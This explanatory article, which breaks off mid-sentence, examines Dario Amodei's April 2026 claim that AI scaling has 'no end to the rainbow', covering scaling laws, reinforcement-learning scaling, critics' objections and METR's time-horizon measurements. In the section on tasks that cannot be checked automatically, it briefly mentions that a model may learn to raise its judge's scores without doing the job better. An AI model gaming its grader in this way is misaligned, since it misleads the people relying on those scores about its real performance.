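# Dario Amodei's April 2026 claim that AI scaling has "no end to the rainbow"

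## The interview and what the sentence claims

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In mid-April 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI scaling has "no end to the rainbow". Scaling is the practice of making models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power. At the time, investors were asking whether the AI boom was a bubble, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

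Amodei trained in physics and moved to biology after his father's death, according to a profile in Big Technology. He then turned to AI and became an early employee of OpenAI. He left in 2020 after clashing with its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's direction and safeguards, according to The Irish Times (2026). Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and the colleagues who left shared two convictions. The first was that models keep improving as developers add more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), with "almost no end to this". The second was that scaling alone would not be enough. The rainbow remark therefore restates a view that Amodei held years before Anthropic's results of spring 2026.

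Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for access to Claude and tools such as Claude Code, a program that writes and edits software. Days before the interview, it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 17 April, Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page carried a report that the White House chief of staff would meet Amodei about the model. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Hegseth said this required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, and that Amodei rejected this reading of the law.

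### How a model learns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to calculate a probability for each piece of text that might come next in a passage. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model on passages from an enormous collection, compares each prediction with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The model's error, or "loss", is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct piece. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program repeats this process over trillions of pieces, and the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the training compute.

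Reinforcement learning, or RL, comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as solving a problem from a mathematics contest or writing a program that must pass certain tests. A grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. Some scores are objective, such as whether a program passes its tests, and others depend on people's judgement of an answer.

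Neither stage aims to teach every skill separately. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects that as RL training likewise broadens from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, skills will increasingly carry over to tasks outside the training set. He also told Patel that RL results improve "log-linearly" with training, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points.

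### What Amodei told the newspaper

The interview is probably the article with the quotation "I don't want AI turned on our own people" in its headline, which is listed in the show notes for the Financial Times' 6 May podcast episode, *AI Labs* (2026). The AI news site The Decoder gives the key sentences in English in *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. Lapshin and Kotova, writing for the business site Oninvest, retell far more of the conversation, and their account is a good guide to what Amodei argued. It is a poor guide to his wording because software translated their text back into English, turning his pet phrase "big blob of compute" into "Big Computing Coma".

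The interview begins with regulation. Amodei wanted governments to treat AI as they treat cars and aircraft, which are hugely valuable but kill people when manufacturers build them badly. He suggested that an outside body, perhaps the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, could set the standards. He expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Some analysts had suggested that Mythos gave Anthropic the capabilities of a state, and Amodei agreed that it would be dangerous for any one company or country to have sole control of such technology. He said Anthropic was working closely with others for that reason.

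Amodei was more pessimistic about jobs than most people in his position. He had already warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. He told the newspaper that the industry should not play down the disruption, and that it had issued plenty of warnings but had yet to deliver the benefits. In The Decoder's wording, he said AI could only "diffuse at the speed of trust", and that trust was scarce.

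The interview then turned to talk of an AI bubble. Amodei was convinced that the "big blob of compute" had a long way to go. This is his name for the idea that a few scalable inputs matter far more than clever methods. "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow," he said, and added, "We don't see anything slowing down."

In the last part of the conversation, Amodei compared the present to the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid American growth after the Civil War when railway and steel magnates made enormous fortunes. He said that a few extremely lucky billionaires, including himself, had done the same and owed something back. He harshly criticized technology magnates who buy a media outlet because they resent their press coverage, but he declined to name any. Lapshin and Kotova report him arguing that the duty to give does not depend on thanks, and that he would owe just as much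 if newspapers accused him of torturing puppies.

The factual half of that comparison is, if anything, too mild. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the largest American fortunes with total wealth and with GDP, and by both measures found wealth more concentrated at the very top now than at any time in the Gilded Age. The moral half is more contested among Amodei's peers. In May 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued that his companies would do much more for society than his charitable giving, and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as Semafor reported. Amodei could have made the same argument, since he predicts in his essays that AI will bring enormous advances in biology and economic development, which would make Anthropic's products more valuable to society than any donation. He still treats giving as a separate obligation, and Anthropic's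 cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Investors value AI companies so highly because they expect scaling to keep working, so how large that debt becomes depends on whether it does.

### Three readings

"No end to the rainbow" could mean that progress is not slowing at present, or that Amodei expects no slowdown in the next few years. Taken literally, it means that there is no ceiling, so models would keep improving however much compute developers had already used. These claims differ greatly in strength, and a listener who accepts the weakest can easily come away believing the strongest.

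When Amodei says "We don't see anything slowing down," he is reporting an observation, which supports the claim about the present. Anthropic is well placed to make it because its staff watch the loss curves and test scores of models that outsiders will not use for months. For the same reason, the observation may also cover the next release or two. The newspaper's readers still have to take Amodei's word for it, because he offered them no curve to inspect.

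It also depends on a condition that Amodei left unspoken. Suppose that a test score *S* follows the log-linear pattern he described to Patel:

*S* = *a* + *b* log *C*

where *C* is training compute and *a* and *b* are constants. If a company multiplies *C* by the same factor every year, *S* climbs by the same amount every year and nobody sees a slowdown. If one year the company cannot afford the next multiplication, progress slows, although the formula holds as well as it ever did. An expectation that nothing will slow in the next few years therefore needs two premises beyond the observation: that the pattern continues, and that somebody goes on paying for it.

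For the claim that no ceiling exists, the observation is close to worthless. Many things that grow towards a limit follow a logistic curve, on which the growth rate at any moment is

*k*(1 − *x*/*L*)

where *x* is the present level, *L* the limit and *k* the rate at the very start. At one percent of the limit, growth runs at 99% of its initial rate. At ten percent it runs at 90%, and noisy benchmarks could easily hide the difference. Yet from that point the quantity needs only a little more than three of its original doubling times to reach half the limit, where the growth rate has fallen by half. Somebody standing at the ten percent mark could say quite truthfully that nothing was slowing down. AI capability may not follow a logistic curve, of course. But an unslowed trend is what one would see early on with or without a ceiling, so seeing one cannot settle the matter.

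Amodei probably does not hold the literal view. In 2023 he said "almost no end", and when he speaks at length he attaches odds and exceptions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described models advancing from high-school level to undergraduate level to the beginnings of PhD level, concluded that the trend pointed to 2026 or 2027, and added that there were "still worlds where it doesn't happen". He told Patel there was a 90% chance of reaching, within ten years, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He assigned about half of the remaining doubt to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This forecast about the coming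 years, with its uncertainty stated, is a much better claim than the metaphor.

### "Near the end of the exponential"

Two months before Amodei told the Financial Times that there was "no end to the rainbow", he told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential". The two statements seem to contradict each other.

The context removes most of it. Amodei was complaining that the public hadn't noticed how close the end was, and that people inside and outside the industry were still arguing about the same old political issues. The complaint makes little sense if he meant that progress would fizzle out, since nobody needs an urgent warning about that. Patel took him to be predicting that something would arrive, and asked why he expected it in one year and not ten. Amodei answered with his odds on the "country of geniuses". By "the end", then, he meant reaching that level of AI, which can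 be near even if progress hasn't slowed and isn't expected to slow soon.

The interview gives less support to the literal claim. If the curve has no ceiling, "the end" is an odd name for the country of geniuses, which would be only one point along it. Amodei might reply that models will keep improving after they pass the best human experts, but he did not argue this to Patel. He described two fast curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy, and he dismissed as a caricature the idea that self-improving AI would be building structures around the sun almost at once. He said Anthropic's revenue, which had grown roughly tenfold a year, could not follow that curve forever because "the GDP is only so large". He did not set a comparable limit on capability, but he also gave no reason to think capability is unlimited.

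Some of the confusion comes from the word "exponential". Revenue can double because it is measured in dollars, but the climb from high-school student to undergraduate to PhD has no unit, so it is unclear what would count as a slowdown. Amodei gave a partial answer in another February 2026 conversation, where he called intelligence the product of something like a chemical reaction. When the host, Nikhil Kamath, pressed him to say what intelligence was, he described it in terms of measurable abilities, including translating, writing code and answering questions about a story, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. By that definition, a slowdown means slower improvement on tests of such abilities, and it can show up on some tests before others.

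### The seller's interest

Amodei has a large financial stake in the claim. In January 2026 Anthropic was in talks to raise $25 billion or more at a valuation of $350 billion. By June it had closed a $65 billion round at $965 billion and filed for a share listing (Fortune, 2026). In October Fortune put the holdings of Anthropic's seven cofounders at $200 billion, split almost evenly, or more than $28 billion each. Investors at such prices are paying for future growth, much of which depends on models continuing to improve. Critics in Silicon Valley told the Financial Times that Amodei's principles neatly fit his company's commercial interests. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), noticed the same fit in Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI but did not take it as proof of insincerity.

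Kahn was right not to. A statement is stronger evidence the more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. A chief executive whose company is preparing to sell shares might well say "we don't see anything slowing down" in both cases, and to the extent that he would, the remark should move a listener very little in either direction. Amodei's financial interest makes his word weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown.

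Amodei's beliefs from before he had a stake count for more. He wrote down the big blob of compute hypothesis in 2017, years before Anthropic existed, and says that when he first saw scaling at work in language models, in 2019, he gave it even odds. The same belief has also led him to conclusions that do not obviously help to sell shares. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the pace of AI's growth called for restraint (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a…*).

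Patel asked Amodei why he was not buying far more compute if he thought the country of geniuses was so near. Amodei explained, as Fortune (2026) also reported in February, that Anthropic had to commit to computing capacity in advance and could go bankrupt if revenue arrived even a year later than forecast. Anthropic was therefore planning more cautiously than the largest technology companies, which were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Amodei may be nearly certain that the models will keep improving, but he was not prepared to risk the company on a forecast of how soon customers would pay for them.

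## The "big blob of compute" hypothesis and scaling laws

Amodei's confidence in scaling goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He seems never to have published it, so outsiders know it from his own accounts, the fullest of which he gave Patel in February 2026. The date is slightly uncertain because he remembers that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The document was not mainly about language models. OpenAI was also training programs to play the video game Dota and to control robots, and Amodei had noticed that in all of these projects new techniques mattered little compared with a few plain inputs. He thinks the document listed seven of these inputs.

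Amodei had first noticed the pattern while working on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He told Patel in their 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that results consistently improved as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data. At the time, he thought this was peculiar to speech recognition. Ilya Sutskever, who would soon cofound OpenAI, had a broader explanation: "The models, they just want to learn." On this view, a researcher's job was mostly to remove obstacles to that learning.

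### The seven factors

Raw compute is first on the list. For each piece of text, or token, a model with *N* parameters does about 2*N* operations to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then does about 4*N* more to work out how each parameter should change. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A developer with little compute has to use a smaller model, less text or both, and a small model has too little capacity to learn the rarer patterns in language.

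Quantity of data comes next. A large model trained repeatedly on the same small dataset begins to memorise it. Its loss on that dataset keeps falling, but its loss on unfamiliar text stops falling and eventually rises. Researchers can easily mistake this shortage of data for a failure of scaling. Amodei said in 2023 that many researchers saw robotics as a counterexample to scaling, but that he found the usual improvement within the little data available from robots.

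The data must also be good and broad. Amodei's evidence is the step from GPT-1, which was trained on fiction, to GPT-2, which was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The broader collection plausibly helped because a model can predict novels by learning the habits of novelists, whereas learning procedures that work in many settings is more useful when the text also includes price lists, arguments and computer code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the largest GPT-2 also had about thirteen times as many parameters as GPT-1 and was trained on far more text.

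The length of training is hard to separate from the amount of data and compute. If a developer goes through the text only once, training for longer means using more of both. It is a separate choice only when the model sees the same text repeatedly. Oddly, the list as Amodei recalled it leaves out model size, which enters through compute as the *N* in 6*ND*.

The fifth factor is an objective, meaning the score that training tries to improve, that "can scale to the moon". It has to keep distinguishing better from worse however good the model becomes. Next-token prediction does this with almost no extra work, because the text contains the right answers and some tokens are always hard to guess. In RL, somebody has to build the tasks and the grader, and tasks stop being useful as the model improves. A common method takes several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that scored above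 the average. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that permanently dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the level at which performance eventually plateaued. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the quality of the score as another thing to scale. Marking only the final answer takes little compute but gives the model little guidance, while using a second model to check intermediate steps gives more guidance but requires additional compute.

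The last two factors, normalisation and conditioning, keep the arithmetic stable. A signal in a model passes through many layers. If each of 100 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up nearly 14,000 times its original size, and if each shrank it by 10%, almost nothing would be left. Developers therefore rescale the numbers between layers so that compute can flow in what Amodei calls a "laminar" way, without turbulence.

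Small numerical details can matter a great deal in RL. One piece of software typically generates the model's attempts and another adjusts its parameters, and rounding causes the two to compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the final layer more precisely in both, the estimated ceiling on the share of problems solved rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Their finished recipe used a different training formula, and with it the fix made little difference on a model of the same size but did help a larger one.

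A result like that seems to conflict with the idea that techniques hardly matter. Amodei can classify the fix as numerical stability, but someone still had to invent it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives a bigger example. Nine months of rebuilding its pretraining methods let the company match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. The hypothesis is more believable if it means that techniques make compute, data and the objective go further but don't replace them.

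### Sutton's bitter lesson

Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as one that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published about two years later. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers work as if they had a fixed amount of it. If the amount were fixed, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people already know about the problem. That helps for a while, until a simpler method using far more computation performs better.

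Sutton and Amodei disagree about data. Amodei relies on human writing, which makes up nearly all of a language model's pretraining data. Sutton counts this writing as human knowledge, which he had warned researchers against relying on. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about his new company Oak Lab, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He said they absorbed computation on an enormous scale, but the finite supply of internet data eventually limits them. He also rejected the common reading of his essay as an argument against ingenuity, saying that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided the algorithms improve with more computation. Sutton thus gives a large role to the ingenuity that Amodei plays down.

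### The laws of pretraining

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues turned the hunch into numbers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Amodei was one of the authors, and Kaplan became Anthropic's chief scientist. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss *L* fell as a power of each input, as long as the other inputs were plentiful:

*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

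*L* ∝ *D*^(−0.095)

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

In the last line *C* is training compute, divided in the best way between model size and text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Here is what happens to a model that starts with a loss of 3.00:

| Compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Fall per unit of added compute | Typical probability given to the correct token |
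|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.036 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 0.0032 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 0.00029 | 12.0% |

Every row follows the same law, so the points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The step from 10 to 100 takes ten times as much extra compute as the step from 1 to 10 and reduces the loss by slightly less, so each extra unit of compute lowers the loss only about an eleventh as much. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and a developer can see them at every step while the law still holds.

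Kaplan's team advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times larger and use not quite twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*, with *C* ≈ 6*ND*

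*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite text. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. Since the two terms shrink at similar rates, a developer should enlarge the model and the text about equally.

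DeepMind could test this on two models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. By the 6*ND* rule, they took roughly the same compute to train. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better across a wide range of tests.

If Chinchilla had ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training text, Hoffmann's formula would put its loss at about 1.86. That is a cut of 4%, compared with 11% in the worked example, because extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69. Kaplan's simpler law has no floor, so with enough compute its predicted loss would approach zero. That is impossible for text that isn't fully predictable, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

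Later researchers corrected both papers. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreement between the two to details of the earlier paper's method, such as its count of the final layer's computation and its training settings for small models. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (2024) recovered Hoffmann's data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit raised *E* to 1.82 and changed the other constants, *B* most of all. The advice to grow model and text together still held, but the estimated room for improvement shrank. Chinchilla is about 0.25 above the floor with the original numbers and about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. Re-analyzing one graph thus cut the estimate by about a third, which makes these formulas an uncertain guide to how far scaling can go.

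### From loss to ability

Loss is only loosely linked to the useful abilities that customers care about. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that developers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures but found it very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or start to write code. He compared this with weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day.

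Some of the suddenness comes from how tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token has to be right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Amodei described much the same pattern with addition, where the probability of the right answer climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gave it.

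Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are unimportant. A model can lower its loss by predicting ordinary words slightly better while learning nothing about the one line a program depends on. Amodei did not expect good values to emerge from scale, because a model trained to predict text learns what is likely to come next, which doesn't determine how it should behave.

So an 11% cut in loss might bring a dramatic new ability or one that hardly anybody notices. How large the gains look also depends a lot on the measure. The table's last column expresses the same improvement as a probability, *e*^(−*L*), and on that scale the gains get larger from row to row.

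### Reinforcement learning: straight lines and S-curves

Amodei told Patel in February that RL shows the same scaling as pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks as well as mathematics contests. Patel had just remarked that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Khatri and colleagues had in fact proposed one four months earlier, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of work by AI chips. Their formula for the share of problems solved, *R*, is

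*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets the steepness. When *B* = 1, a tenfold increase in compute, from about a third of *C*ₘ to about three times *C*ₘ, takes the model from 24% to 76% of its total gain. Another tenfold increase takes it to 97%, and another to 99.7%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

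The log-linear gains Amodei describes are compatible with a curve that later levels off, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when the compute axis is logarithmic. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a straight line because most of its runs ended too early to show a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both shapes to the first part of two training runs, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued the runs to almost twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Log-linear gains reported by Amodei, or by Meta, which published similar graphs in April 2026, may therefore be accurate without being much of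 a guide to the next tenfold increase in compute.

The plateau is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. Khatri's formula describes one model training on one fixed set of problems, and no model can solve more than 100% of them. The ceiling also moved when the researchers changed the setup. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final level. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studied RL outside language models and measured performance with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and have no built-in maximum. The rating rose log-linearly with compute, and forecasts held for up to a hundred times the compute used to fit them.

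Shen and colleagues also studied how the two stages of training combine. They chose chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move. Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned first from human games, then from puzzles through RL. Models with lower loss after pretraining did better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text. As the total training budget grew, the best plan gave RL a larger share, which rose from 5% to 32% for one small model. These results fit Amodei's picture of RL as a second stage that builds on the first. They also mean that a stall in pretraining would eventually hurt RL.

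Amodei's most important claim about RL is that skills will spread to new tasks once training becomes broad enough, as they did with GPT-2. The public evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding but did not make it better at everything else.

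Especially in mathematics, the trained models often solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, as if they had become more reliable at familiar methods and less likely to find unusual ones. On the same questions, Qwen used an average of 2.7 distinct approaches after RL, down from 3.2. There were also signs of discovery. About one in eight of its answers took an approach absent from sixteen attempts by the original model, and its success rate within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task it had almost always failed.

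Amodei could fairly answer that RL training on one or two subjects is comparable to GPT-1, and that nobody should expect it to generalise until it covers hundreds. He may be right, but the experiments that would show it are expensive, and the companies that can afford them publish few details.

### Longer reasoning at run time

RL also trains models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to use compute. Each token of reasoning requires roughly another 2*N* operations. OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024 and showed that its scores on a mathematics contest rose with the logarithm of compute, both in training and while the model was answering. Amodei's seven factors, as he recalls them, concern training, so reasoning at run time extends his hypothesis more than it confirms it.

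A model can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. But the user needs to identify a correct attempt, which is easy when a program can run tests and much harder when the task is to write a good business plan.

During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. For the hardest problems, Meta runs several agents in parallel so that the user doesn't have to wait much longer. In that mode, the model scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Longer reasoning and parallel agents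 add to the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for training once per model.

### Objections and Amodei's replies

People learn from far less data than models do. Someone who took in 20,000 words a day would encounter about 130 million by age 18. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens processes more than 50,000 times as many. Paraphrasing Sutton, Patel objected to Amodei that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel, so the industry must be scaling the wrong thing.

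Sutton's own argument in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, was somewhat different. He complained that language models learn what a person would say in a situation but have no goal in the outside world, and that they never try something, see what happens and change as a result. He pointed out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school.

Amodei agreed that the difference in data was a "genuine puzzle" but guessed that it probably didn't matter. A model starts as random numbers, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Once trained, a model also learns from the text in its context. It can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read.

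Sutskever had already questioned the appeal to evolution in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview. He accepted that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but said it can hardly explain why they learn mathematics and programming so well, because their distant ancestors did neither. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. Amodei's comparison with evolution does not answer this objection.

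Amodei argues more convincingly that inefficient learning needn't matter, because once a model has learned a skill, every copy has it. This works wherever enough examples exist, and less well for knowledge that nobody has written down. Patel gave the example of a video editor who spends six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei expected a future model to learn these by studying old edits, reading viewers' reactions and asking questions. He said models already do something similar when they read a whole codebase that a new employee would need months to understand. Patel objected that programmers are unusual in having so much of their shared knowledge written down. Amodei saw a good chance that models would learn continually on the job within a year or two, but thought they could achieve most of the same results without it.

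Sutskever argued more broadly that AI had returned to an "age of research". He said that from 2020 to 2025 companies had all followed the recipe of adding compute and data, which was a safe investment because it reliably produced a better model. Now the data was running short, and he did not believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He suspected that companies made the problem worse by choosing RL tasks that resembled the tests they wanted to do well on.

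He also pointed out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, never used more than 64 chips for an experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became important only as people tried it with more compute. Researchers can apparently find a good idea with little compute but still need a great deal to learn how good it is.

Three days after the interview, Sutskever softened his position. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but "something important" would still be missing. His remaining disagreement with Amodei is over whether a country of geniuses needs the missing thing. Amodei told Patel only that existing methods might be enough. Sutskever has his own commercial interest, since his company has raised far less money than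 its largest rivals and needs ideas to matter more than scale. The improvement of models during 2026 is consistent with both men's positions.

Amodei's remaining technical doubt is about tasks that nobody can check automatically, such as writing a novel. A developer can ask people or another model to judge the results, but people are slow and expensive, and a model may learn to get higher scores from its judge without doing the job any better. Amodei is counting on skills carrying over from tasks that a program can check, and says he already sees this happening. Patel asked why checking should matter so much if models really generalise. Amodei answered that any failure would be partial, with models mastering everything checkable but only some of the rest. His answer is reasonable, but it is also a substantial concession, because a great deal of skilled work can't be checked automatically.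 The results of Cheng and colleagues are a reason for caution, since their models' gains in mathematics did not reliably carry over even to other tasks with clear scores.

### What would refute the hypothesis

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei how he would explain it if scaling stalled before reaching human level. Amodei said developers might run out of data or compute, or have the wrong architecture. If none of those was the cause, he would blame next-token prediction and turn to RL. Most of these explanations are compatible with the hypothesis, because data, compute and the objective are all on his list of factors that matter. Since so many failures could be explained this way, someone needs to set a test for the hypothesis in advance.

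Such a test exists for pretraining. A developer fits a curve to the losses of small models, uses it to predict the loss of a much larger one, and trains that model on plenty of broad data with numerically stable arithmetic. If the loss came out far above the forecast, and changing the architecture didn't help, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. It would be equally strong evidence if the loss matched the forecast but the model was no more capable than its predecessor.

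A company could test Amodei's claim about RL by training models on ten kinds of work, then a hundred, then a thousand, and evaluating them on kinds left out of the training, including some that only human experts can grade. If he is right, performance on the left-out work should rise as the training broadens. If it stayed flat, the comparison with GPT-2 would fail and companies would have to teach skills more or less one at a time.

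Amodei's claim that cleverness matters little would also be wrong if Sutskever's or Sutton's company built a model that matched the best ones after learning from a thousandth of the data, and rivals could not catch up by scaling up the old method. This would be true even if the new method also improved with compute. A benchmark on which every model scores close to 100% would not be evidence against the claim, and neither would an RL run that stopped improving on one set of problems. Amodei said that skills already transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which suggests that Anthropic has some of the results that would settle the question for RL, but he gave Patel no figures.

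## Whether AI progress slowed: the measurements

Outsiders can check Amodei's claim that "We don't see anything slowing down" because two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, plotted the progress of AI models before and after the interview.

AI can improve less per unit of compute and still improve as quickly each month, as long as companies keep multiplying their compute. Diminishing returns to compute are part of the scaling laws, so Amodei's remark must be about the monthly pace.

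A test on which models already score close to the maximum can't show either kind of slowing. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 80.8% two months earlier, so the gain was 13.1 points. Even a perfect successor could gain only 6.1 points, so a graph of the scores would show progress slowing by more than half.

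### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies mainly on estimates. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

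*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives a formula for horizons at other success rates, which puts the 80% horizon at *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

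A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

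*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on the new collection, compared with every 109 days on the old one, so changing the tasks raised the measured speed by about a fifth.

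A rough doubling time needs only two models. The 2025 paper put o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 295 days later. Twelve hours is about 6.5 times as long as 110 minutes, which is 2.71 doublings, and

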